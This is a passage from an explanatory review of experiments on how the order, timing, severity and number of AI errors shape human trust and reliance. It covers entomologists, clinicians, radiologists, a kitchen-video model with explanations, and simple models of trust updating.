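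Trained participants' estimates could fall above or below the true accuracy of 47.5% depending on the order, which suggests that both orders had some effect. But 47.5% may be the wrong baseline for people who miss some errors. Suppose an entomologist accepts all 19 correct labels and catches only 15 of the 21 wrong ones. She would think that 25 of the 40 labels were correct, or 62.5%, whatever the order. A mixed-order group would have shown what such participants normally estimate.

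The sequences are also very unlikely to occur by chance. A random shuffle of the 40 images would put all 19 correct labels first about once in 131 billion tries. Real users are likely to see something much closer to a mixture. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an order effect exists among people with training, but a poor guide to how large it would be in ordinary use.

### Expertise or the ability to see errors

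The experiment doesn't establish that expertise itself makes people vulnerable to first impressions, because the experts may simply have been better at seeing the AI's errors. The novices trusted the AI highly and overestimated its accuracy, as one would expect if they missed many of the wrong labels.

The novices came mostly from computing, so the two groups may also have differed from the start in what they expected of an image classifier. Members of the trained group needed only a year of coursework, which is a low bar for expertise. A student at that level may recognise a common beetle but struggle with a butterfly that has close lookalikes.

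Nourani and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that each image's label was correct. If novices were as confident in wrong labels as in correct ones, they weren't seeing the errors. If some novices did see them, one could check whether those novices showed an order effect. The researchers used the confidence ratings to keep participants' attention on the images, and their reported results do not include such an analysis.

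Some later evidence favours the simpler explanation. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that seeing an AI tool's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. Participants used the tool to check whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, which required no specialist knowledge. So an order effect probably doesn't require expertise when ordinary people can check the outputs themselves. But being able to see errors doesn't guarantee a large effect. Pesenti and colleagues' lay participants could look for the faces in the photographs themselves, and order hardly changed their opinion of the model.

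Professionals can also miss an AI's errors. In an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions, with and without advice from CORA, a language-model assistant that gave citations with its advice. In 23 cases, a physician started with the correct answer but judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong one. The physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of those cases, and so would have seen the AI's error as a success.

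Radiologists can miss errors as well. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The next table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
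|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, experience roughly doubled the chance of a correct rating, but even very experienced readers were right less than half the time. If experts have to notice errors before their order can affect judgement, the order effect should be stronger in the most experienced group than in the least experienced.

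Dratsch and colleagues' design can't test whether early errors change how experts judge an AI, because no group saw the errors first. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often if the first ten had not all been correct.

A study could separate expertise from error detection by telling half of the novices after each image whether the label was correct. If those novices showed as large an order effect as the trained participants, knowing about the errors would be enough to explain the effect. If trained participants who received the same feedback still showed a larger effect, expertise would be contributing to the effect too. An entomologist might recognise that some mistakes are much worse than others, as the participant who called them scandalous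 apparently did.

### Nurses and physicians who received feedback

In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave healthcare workers feedback after every case. They recruited participants through a paid online panel in August and September 2025, and analysed the answers of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Participants reported their own professions, and nobody checked their licences.

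Each person read 21 short, fictional patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. The researchers had drafted the material with GPT-4 and deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong, so the AI's accuracy was 47.6%, almost the same as the insect classifier's. A physician checked the cases and confirmed which recommendations were correct. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, answered three questions about it, and only then learned whether the AI had been right. The researchers averaged the three answers into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants gained 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and otherwise lost 10.

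Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding those decisions changes the figures to 51.7% and 13.2%.

The participants weren't accepting advice at random, although these numbers look poor. They made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 decisions (66%), whereas rejecting all the advice would have been right 52% of the time. They also trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), before they had received any feedback on the case. Many people evidently had some doubts about wrong advice but accepted it anyway. An order effect on trust might therefore have only a limited effect on such people's decisions.

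The researchers randomly assigned 34 people to each of two fixed series of 21 cases. In series A, trust fell by an average of 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points over the series. In series B, trust did not clearly change (an estimated rise of 0.004 points per case, with a confidence interval from −0.022 to 0.030). The difference between the two trends was statistically clear.

It is tempting to attribute this difference to the order of the errors, since the two series placed some of the later errors in different positions. But several other things differed as well:

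- The two series contained different patients. The researchers tried to make them similar in difficulty but didn't match them on ratings collected beforehand.
- Within each series, every case had a fixed position and a fixed status as correct or wrong. If the later cases in series A happened to have less convincing recommendations, trust would have fallen even if people had ignored everything that came before.
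- People had 45 seconds per case in series B and as long as they liked in series A. All 50 missing decisions came from series B.
- In series B, 25 of the 34 participants had more than ten years of experience, compared with 13 of 34 in series A.

The last difference arose despite random assignment. It could matter because, in an exploratory analysis, people with more than ten years of experience distinguished more sharply between correct and wrong advice. Their trust scores for wrong recommendations dropped 0.70 points more than those of less experienced people. This fits the idea that experience helps people see errors, but Choudhury and colleagues regard the analysis only as a source of hypotheses.

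The comparison would not have tested what happens when errors come first, even if the two series had been otherwise identical, because both began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. They had the same pattern of correct and wrong advice through the eighth case.

Another difference is that Choudhury and colleagues asked about trust in each recommendation, whereas Nourani and colleagues asked about the insect classifier as a whole. In series A, average trust rose from 5.04 on the first case to 5.38 on the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 on the fifth, the first with a wrong recommendation. Participants gave that rating before they knew the recommendation was wrong, so the drop probably reflects doubts about that recommendation. The average on the last case (3.21 in series A and 4.32 in series B) likewise measures trust in one recommendation, not in the AI overall.

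Some evidence suggests that opinions carried over from case to case. A trust score one point higher on one case was associated with a score 0.27 points higher on the next, after adjusting for whether the current advice was correct. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this could simply mean that some people tend to give higher ratings than others. If the carry-over is real and nothing else sustains an early impression, a one-point difference would shrink to about 0.02 points three cases later. That effect would be too weak to explain the lasting distrust that some of the trained insect reviewers described.

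### Other recent studies of professionals

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have repeated Nourani and colleagues' comparison by showing professionals the same AI outputs with either the correct or the wrong ones first. The closest is the small study of diagnostic suggestions without AI, which found no clear order effect among its 38 participants.

Recent experiments with professionals have mostly varied things other than the order of the AI's errors. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions with AI advice, and examined how their reliance was related to traits such as a general willingness to trust technology. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice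 and relied little on the AI overall. Choudhury and colleagues' own participants accepted half of all wrong recommendations, possibly because most were nurses judging diagnoses that they wouldn't normally make alone, while the dermatologists were working within their own specialty.

In another experiment, pharmacists checked filled prescriptions with the help of an AI that recognised pills. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* compares advice shown before the pharmacist's decision with advice shown afterwards. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct pill, trust fell most if the pharmacist had already accepted it. A pharmacist who has just identified the pill is well placed to recognise the AI's mistake, so this result also suggests that errors reduce trust more when people can see them clearly. However, the experiment concerns the timing of advice within a single case, so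 it does not show whether an early mistake reduces trust more than a late one.

Direct evidence is lacking partly because researchers follow good experimental practice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. In 42 of the diagnostic studies, clinicians interpreted cases with and without AI. Such experiments typically randomise the order of the cases or have clinicians work under both conditions with a break in between. Randomising keeps order from distorting the comparison between human and AI-assisted performance, but it also prevents any group from consistently seeing the AI start well or badly.

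Those studies might still contain useful data. With random order, some clinicians will have seen several AI errors early on and others hardly any. If the researchers recorded each clinician's sequence, they could check whether those who saw more errors early followed less of the AI's advice later. The sequences would differ much less than in the entomology experiment, so finding an effect would require many clinicians, but the participants would be real professionals, in some cases working with real AI systems.

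## How much does one error cost, and does it matter when it comes?

A single error can lower trust a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how serious it is and when researchers measure trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people recruited online a series of 14 images labelled by a partly simulated classifier, with at most one wrong label. People who saw a severe mistake on the last image rated their trust in the classifier at 2.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 in a matching group that saw no mistakes. A minor mistake had no visible effect at any point in the series.

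Other experiments have found that early errors do more harm than late ones. The findings probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things, at different times after the error.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) describes the best-known experiments on this subject, five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. They first saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, and then chose whose forecasts to rely on. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human overall. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

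Choosing the worse forecaster is a clear case of under-reliance. But the main comparison was between people who had and had not seen the algorithm's record, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single error.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two later experiments, on a statistical prediction task, in which people's aversion to the AI disappeared when its error became smaller or the human forecaster's error became larger. People turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human, and an error larger than they expected from the AI was not enough on its own.

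In *Algorithm Correction Appreciation*, Sun (2020) let participants choose between relying on an algorithm and relying on themselves. Participants avoided the algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed them. Their trust returned when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. This suggests that an error reduces trust less if people think the system won't repeat it.

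Tariq and colleagues tested whether people judge algorithms more harshly because algorithms are the newer method. In the first of two studies, 594 US residents read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an admissions algorithm. The officer or algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Participants also read that either human officers or algorithms were the long-established method. They then rated how serious the mistakes were and how concerned they felt, on scales from 1 to 6. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

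| Established method | Algorithm made the mistakes | Human made the mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The bias against the algorithm shrank by more than half when algorithms were the established method, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. Ratings of the human became harsher by 0.37, while ratings of the algorithm became more lenient by only 0.10. If this holds outside the laboratory, people may stop preferring humans to AI as AI becomes routine, without becoming more forgiving of its errors. However, the participants only read a summary of the mistakes and might have reacted differently if they had relied on the algorithm themselves.

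### What trust loses after a failure and gains after a success

To measure more directly how much one error lowers trust, researchers have to ask people for a rating after every trial. Yu, Conway and colleagues did this in *User Trust Dynamics* (2017) with 21 people, most of them university students and the rest IT professionals. A simulated quality monitor told them whether a drinking glass was faulty, and they decided whether to pass it or examine it. They then saw the glass's real condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each person worked with four monitors for 30 trials each. The first monitor was always right. The other three, which came in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

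Failures changed trust more than successes did, and the changes became smaller as people got used to a monitor. Trust in the perfect monitor settled after 13 trials, and trust in the others after about 20 to 26.

It is tempting to read the larger effect of failures as a negativity effect. But an unbiased person would also react more strongly to the failures of a system that is usually right. Suppose she currently estimates its accuracy at m. If she learns by simple counting, as in the Bayesian standard described earlier, and her estimate so far rests on N outcomes (including the two imagined ones), then

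- a success raises her estimate by (1 − m) / (N + 1)
- a failure lowers it by m / (N + 1)

The loss is therefore m / (1 − m) times the gain. If she thinks a monitor is 80% accurate, one failure should lower her trust four times as much as one success raises it, and at 90%, nine times as much. If losses were no larger than gains, her trust in an 80% accurate monitor would keep rising, because successes are four times as common. A study demonstrates a negativity effect only if the loss is more than m / (1 − m) times the gain.

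The model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) can distinguish a negativity effect from equal weighting of successes and failures. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount w to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount v to β. The expected level of trust is α / (α + β). If v equals w, the person weighs successes and failures equally, even though a failure of a good system still lowers trust more than a success raises it. A negativity effect means that v is larger than w.

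The model has, by design, three properties that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang et al., 2021) describes in studies of automation. Trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before (continuity), failures affect it more than successes do (negativity bias), and it settles over repeated interactions (stabilization). In the model, trust settles because α + β keeps growing, so each new outcome changes trust less.

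After s successes and f failures, the model's expected trust is

(α₀ + sw) / (α₀ + β₀ + sw + fv)

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. Only the totals appear in this formula, so someone who follows the model exactly has a negativity effect but no order effect, however large v is. The reviewer from earlier who counts every error twice is an example, with w = 1 and v = 2.

Real people also differ in which failures they mind. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose when people learned the outcomes of an accurate AI's predictions. But if the AI had just done worse than the person, both trust and the accuracy of the person's own predictions fell on the next task. So an AI error may reduce trust only slightly if the person would have made it too.

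People also have to notice an error before it lowers their trust in the AI. Yu and colleagues gave feedback after every trial. Without it, noticing an error may depend on how sure people are of their own answers. Jones and colleagues found that true claims persuaded people more than false ones only in interactive conversations and only when people were already confident of the right answer.

Very few of these measurements come from professionals. Yu and colleagues studied IT workers who had no special knowledge of glassware. Choudhury and colleagues studied nurses and physicians, but the participants rated single recommendations, and those ratings are weak evidence of how much their trust in the system fell.

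The clearest sample of professionals is military. Kox's *Maintaining human-AI trust* describes an experiment in which civilians and military personnel searched abandoned buildings with the support of a small drone. Halfway through, the AI agent failed to warn them of a hazard. Trust fell less if the agent had said it was uncertain when it gave the bad advice. But the failure always came halfway through, so the experiment can't show whether an early failure reduces soldiers' trust more than a late one.

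### Experiments that move a single error

To test whether timing matters, researchers have to keep the error the same and change when it occurs. In Freel and colleagues' September 2024 experiment, each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children aged 13 to 17. The classifier's mistake was always a false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. It came on the first image, on the last, at a random point in between, or not at all. A separate group of 117 people had judged how severe the possible mistakes were.

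Participants said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct one. They rated their trust only once, after all 14 images. The table shows the averages on the 5-point scale.

| Mistake | First image | Random position | Last image | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The two groups in the last column saw no mistakes, yet their average trust ratings differ by 0.14, which gives a sense of how much these averages vary by chance. Minor mistakes made less difference than that. A severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.68, or about one standard deviation, and a severe mistake at the beginning lowered it by 0.42.

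Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most damage and suggest recency bias as the likely cause. Their evidence is stronger for the effect of severity than for the effect of timing. The overall test of timing was significant (p < 0.001), but it included the groups that saw no mistake. Without those groups, p rose to 0.047, and the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

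Comparing a severe mistake on the first image with the same kind of mistake on the last isolates the effect of timing. This comparison is not on the list of significant differences between individual groups. The gap was 0.26 points across both scenarios. If the groups were about equal in size, that would be borderline as a single test (p of about 0.05), before any correction for the many other comparisons.

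The apparent difference between the two scenarios is also uncertain. Freel and colleagues found significant differences between groups only in the military scenario, and concluded that people are more forgiving in social media moderation. But a severe mistake at the end also lowered trust in the moderation scenario, by an estimated 0.55 points, compared with 0.85 in the military scenario. The adjusted p-value for the 0.55-point drop was 0.34, but the correction was very strict. If it covered all 120 possible pairs of the 16 groups, the unadjusted value was about 0.003. A direct test found no evidence that the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the scenarios (p = 0.58).

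Two earlier papers on algorithms suggest the opposite. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments comparing a substantial error made soon after people started using a predictive algorithm with one made after extended use. The early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one. When people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

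In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

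The robot studies that Freel and colleagues cite also have conflicting results. Luebbers and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a robot less, and thought it less competent, if it failed at the end of a task than if it failed early or midway. Rossi and colleagues (2017) found that severe errors at the beginning affected trust more than those at the end.

| Study | Measure | Which error did more harm |
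|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues, 2017 | Trust in a robot | Early, if severe |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Reliance after the error | Early |
| Kahr and colleagues, 2024 | Trust and reliance during the task | Early, most clearly for reliance |
| Luebbers and colleagues, 2024 | Trust in a robot after the experiment | Late |
| Freel and colleagues, 2025 | Trust after the last image | Late, if severe |

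### Why early errors look worse in some studies and late errors in others

The table shows that, apart from Rossi and colleagues, researchers who followed people's behaviour after the error found early errors more harmful, while those who asked for a trust rating at the end found late errors more harmful. Five studies are too few to establish this pattern as a rule, but there are good reasons to expect it.

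The reviewer who counts every error twice shows why the first kind of study might favour late errors, even though she gives an error the same weight whenever it comes. Suppose she sees 14 outputs, one of them wrong, and follows Guo and Yang's model with α and β both starting at 1.

| Position of the error | Trust before the error | Trust after the error | Drop | Trust after output 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
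| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.824 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.800 | 0.123 | 0.824 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 0.824 | 0.110 | 0.824 |

The early error causes about twice as large a drop as the late ones because she has seen few other predictions by then. By the end, the timing makes no difference. A smaller drop after a late error is therefore not enough to show an order effect, since people who see a late error have already seen more correct outputs than people who see an early one.

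The same reviewer could also show the split between trust and reliance that Kahr and colleagues reported. Suppose she follows the algorithm only while her trust in it exceeds her confidence in her own judgement, which is 0.7. After the early error her trust falls to 0.5, so she stops following the advice, and she needs five correct outputs in a row before she starts again. The error at position 12 also lowers her trust, but only to 0.8, so she keeps relying on the advice.

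A threshold like this might also explain why control mattered in Kim and colleagues' experiments. When people must either use a prediction or ignore it, a modest loss of trust can make them ignore it. The same loss leads to only a small adjustment when they can give the prediction a little less weight, and the timing of the error then matters less.

This model can't explain two of the findings on its own. One is Kahr and colleagues' conclusion that trust recovers faster after late errors. In the model, the reviewer regains her previous level of trust after 6 correct outputs if the error came third, but needs 24 if it came twelfth. She has less trust to regain after the late error, but each correct output raises her trust by much less because she has already seen so many. People who recover faster from late errors may be treating them as accidents, as Kahr and colleagues' interpretation implies.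 Alternatively, if recovery means that trust no longer differs significantly from its earlier level, trust would meet that test sooner after a late error because it fell by less.

The other finding, from Kim and colleagues' experiments, is a lasting loss of reliance after an early error. This is a primacy effect if people who saw an early error still rely on the algorithm less once everyone has seen the same outputs. People may start ignoring the algorithm after an error and so miss the successes that would have restored their trust. An early error leaves much more time for this than a late one. The problem might be worse in real use, where people can close the program, than in most laboratory tasks, where they see every output whether they use it or not.

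End-of-task ratings have the opposite tendency. When Freel and colleagues put the mistake on the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier without seeing any correct labels after the mistake. When the mistake was on the first image, participants saw 13 correct labels before rating their trust, and one wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

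The belief-adjustment model predicts this kind of recency. With sensitivity a to errors and b to correct outputs, moving a single error from the first of 14 outputs to the last lowers final trust by

a × (1 − (1 − b)¹³)

With a = b = 0.3, the difference is 0.297, nearly the full fraction that an error removes, because the early error has almost no effect by the end. But if both groups then saw ten more correct outputs, the difference would shrink to less than 0.01. The effect of a late error on a closing rating may therefore be a poor predictor of what people will think of the system a week later.

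Longer studies are needed to find out. Kahr's doctoral thesis of December 2025, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment, run in four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that familiarity made participants more tolerant of errors, and that some first experiences anchored their behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. Kahr also notes that greater tolerance isn't always appropriate, since an experienced user may forgive errors that should be a warning.

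### One misplaced error or a whole block

None of these experiments resembles the one with trained entomologists. The entomologists saw all 21 errors in a single block and showed primacy in their final estimates of accuracy, whereas Freel and colleagues' participants, if anything, showed recency in their final trust.

These results are compatible, because a block of errors gives people much more reason to form a firm opinion than a single error does. After watching a program fail 21 times in a row, people have good reason to think it is bad, and they might dismiss its later successes as luck. They have almost no reason to think it is bad after one failure followed by 13 successes. People therefore seem more likely to discount later successes after a long run of errors than after a single one. Such discounting can produce primacy, which a negativity effect alone cannot.

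Moving one error should also have a much smaller effect than moving all of them. In the belief-adjustment model with both sensitivities at 0.02, putting all the errors last instead of first in the insect series lowers final trust by about 0.11. Moving one error from the first of 40 outputs to the last, with the others correct, lowers it by about 0.01. An effect that small from one minor mistake would be very hard to detect, which fits the similar averages that Freel and colleagues found.

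The single-error experiments are closer to ordinary use, because people using a fairly accurate system will mostly see isolated mistakes. But their results depend heavily on which mistake the researchers choose. In a block of errors, some will be embarrassing and others understandable, so the differences partly average out.

Some experiments place a stretch of poor performance inside a longer series. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of automated driving, people rated their trust at each road intersection. Trust rose gradually while the automation was reliable, dropped sharply when people found that it was imperfect, and then gradually recovered if no further unreliable stretch followed. People who had already had good experiences with advanced vehicle automation tended to start with more trust, so the same failure may have surprised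 them more.

### The number and difficulty of errors in generative AI

Most of these experiments used classifiers or simple advice, but many people now use AI to produce text, images and diagrams. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance on a tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. The 577 participants were US adults recruited online. Each first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, in which the researchers had planted one, three or five errors.

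Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was set at random, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them, so the bids measure reliance with money at stake.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | 50 cents × demonstrated success rate |
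|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But each additional error reduced the average bid by only about 1.5 cents, compared with a 5-cent reduction in the expected reward if the demonstrations were a good guide to success. On this measure, people reacted too little to errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few mistakes make people abandon an algorithm.

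Some participants may have doubted that they could write good prompts, which they had to do themselves. This could explain why they bid so little after seeing only one error, but not why the number of errors mattered so little. If they had expected just 30% of their prompts to be good enough, each error would have lowered bids by the observed 1.5 cents, but the group that saw one error would have bid about 14 cents instead of 27. The number of errors may have mattered little because participants already had strong opinions about AI from their own experience, which ten demonstrations could change only slightly.

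Anthis and colleagues also varied which tasks the tool failed. Current AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, and earlier studies had found that people think less of a system's accuracy after errors on easy tasks. People who saw errors on the simplest diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who saw errors on the most complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). But errors on easy tasks did more to lower how useful people said they expected AI to be (p = 0.036), so the results again differed between a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour.

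This need not conflict with Freel and colleagues' finding that severity matters, because the severity of an error is different from the difficulty of the task. One of their participants pointed out that a false alarm on a battlefield could lead to deaths. A failed diagram means losing the same 50 cents whether it has three boxes or seven.

The diagram experiment also varied when errors came. The ten demonstrations ran, at random, either from roughly the easiest to the hardest or the reverse, so people who saw five errors saw more or less all of them in the first half or all in the second. The design resembles that of the entomology experiment, but with a generative tool and many more people. The main analysis adjusted for task order but did not test whether early errors lowered bids more than late ones. Anthis and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could check. They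 might find little effect, because everyone saw a summary of the tool's results, such as its error rate, before bidding, which could have corrected a mistaken impression left by the order.

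## Do explanations weaken or strengthen the effect of order?

Explanations could either weaken or strengthen the effect of order, and there is too little evidence to say which is more common. An explanation is information shown with an output to account for it, such as a highlighted image region or a written argument. The entomology experiment didn't test whether explanations change the effect of order, because every participant saw highlighted images. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) varied both order and explanations in a study of 110 university students using a real video-recognition model. Order affected the students' errors and their opinion of the model. Explanations made some students more confident but did not clearly change either effect of order.

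### The kitchen-policy experiment

The students had to check whether restaurant staff were following nine kitchen policies, such as a rule against using pineapples on more than three days a week. They had 30 cooking videos and a search tool. A student chose an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted the videos into those where the model had found that activity and those where it had not. Students could also watch the videos themselves.

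Four policies involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. The list began with the model's strengths for some students and its weaknesses for others. The ninth policy, an attention check, always came in the middle. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), the first report of the experiment, states that students could answer in any order. But people in pilot tests had generally worked from the top down, and a tutorial video encouraged students to do the same.

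About half of the students also saw explanations when they opened a video. The explanations showed the video segments most relevant to the model's answer, the three most likely combinations of action, object and location in each segment, and the model's confidence in each component. The other students saw only the video and whether the model counted it as a match. Each of the four groups had 26 to 29 students.

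The next table gives the main results. Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of variation that a factor accounts for, leaving aside what the other factors explain.

| Measure | Effect of order | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the policies | More when strengths came first (F(1,106) = 6.55, η² = 0.058) | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy on the model's strengths | Lower when weaknesses came first (F = 6.24, η² = 0.056) | Not significant |
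| Confidence in those estimates | Lower when weaknesses came first (F = 3.94, η² = 0.036) | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy on the model's weaknesses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Searches per policy | Not significant | Fewer with explanations (F = 4.94, η² = 0.045) |

Students who saw the model's strengths first made more mistakes in the task than those who saw its weaknesses first, but they judged its strengths more accurately. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the model's performance on the components it handled well, although it was more than 92% accurate on each of them.

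In the kitchen experiment, the two orders differed by about half a standard deviation in both task errors and perceived accuracy. Among the trained entomology participants, the difference in perceived accuracy was about 1.4 standard deviations. The effect may have been smaller in the kitchen experiment because its two sequences were less extreme, with students exploring a mixture of good and bad results under each policy.

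Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to over-reliance, suggesting that a good start may have led students to accept the tool's wrong answers later. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the students' errors without measuring how often students accepted wrong results. Order did not significantly affect how long students spent or how many searches they made, so there is no direct evidence that the strengths-first group checked less carefully.

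Tiredness could also have contributed. The policies about weaknesses were probably harder, because the tool gave less help with them. The weaknesses-first group worked on these policies before the students had time to tire, and the other students reached them at the end.

Tiredness is a less convincing explanation for the difference in perceived accuracy, which students estimated after finishing all the policies. This difference looks like primacy, since the weaknesses-first group had the lower opinion of the model's strengths even though it had seen those strengths more recently. But students chose their own searches, so the two groups may have seen different outputs, and part of the difference could come from what they saw rather than the order they saw it in.

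Order may have made no difference to how accurate students thought the model was in its weak areas because many of its errors were hard to find. When the model missed an activity, the video went into the list of non-matches, which was usually the longer list. Nourani and colleagues expect that students overlooked many of these errors.

The 2020 report, the 2021 paper and an extended version from 2022 describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. The 2020 report mentions 114 participants, but its test statistics match those of the later papers and fit a sample of 110.

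### More confidence without better predictions

After the task, students saw 12 video frames, each paired with a search, and guessed whether the model would call the frame a match. Students who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time and the others 60.1%, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so a large benefit from explanations is unlikely on this measure.

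Explanations made students more confident in these predictions on average (F(1,106) = 4.12), but the effect depended on order (interaction F(1,106) = 5.20). Explanations raised confidence by about 0.8 standard deviations (calculated the same way as for the entomology data) among students who saw the weaknesses first, but made practically no difference among those who saw the strengths first.

Without explanations, the weaknesses-first group was less confident than the strengths-first group. With explanations, confidence did not differ significantly between the two orders. Explanations therefore seem to have removed the effect of order on confidence by making the weaknesses-first group more confident, but they did not make its predictions any better. Nourani and colleagues added in 2022 that the pattern was the same for frames showing the model's strengths and those showing its weaknesses.

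Nourani and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the evidence for that is limited because students rated each prediction only as low or high confidence. A student who chose "high" for eight of twelve frames might have meant that she was 60% sure of each, which would have been about right. To show overconfidence, one would need to know how often the high-confidence predictions were correct.

Students who saw the weaknesses first also reported using the explanations less (F(1,156) = 4.76). If so, a bad start may prevent explanations from helping, because people stop reading them. But the test treats three ratings from each of the 54 students as if they came from 162 different people. The result would no longer be significant if the ratings from each student were even slightly correlated with each other, at about 0.1 or more. It would also be a little odd if the students who used the explanations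 least were the ones whose confidence changed most.

### Why the missing interaction is weak evidence

Nourani and colleagues found no evidence that explanations changed the effect of order on task errors. They conclude that explanations alone cannot overcome the bias from first impressions. Their data make it fairly unlikely that explanations remove the bias completely, but the sample was far too small to rule out a partial reduction.

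The interaction is the difference between the effect of order with explanations and the effect without them. With four groups of this size, the estimate of the interaction is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average order effect. In the next table, that average is 0.49 standard deviations, as in the experiment, and explanations reduce the effect of order by different amounts.

| Order effect without explanations | Order effect with explanations | Chance of a significant interaction |
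|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | About 72% |
| 0.73 | 0.25 | About 24% |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | About 13% |

If explanations halved the order effect (as in the last row) or doubled it, an experiment like this would miss the change about seven times out of eight. It would need nearly 1,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting either change.

The result also applies only to the kind of explanation in the kitchen tool, which students could ignore. The study compared students who had access to explanations with students who didn't, and some of those with access may have barely looked at them. An argument displayed next to every answer could have a stronger effect.

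### How medical students weighed explained advice

An explanation could change the effect of order by making trained people more or less likely to recognise an early error. Several experiments have tested how explanations affect the way medical students and clinicians use individual AI outputs, but none compared different orders.

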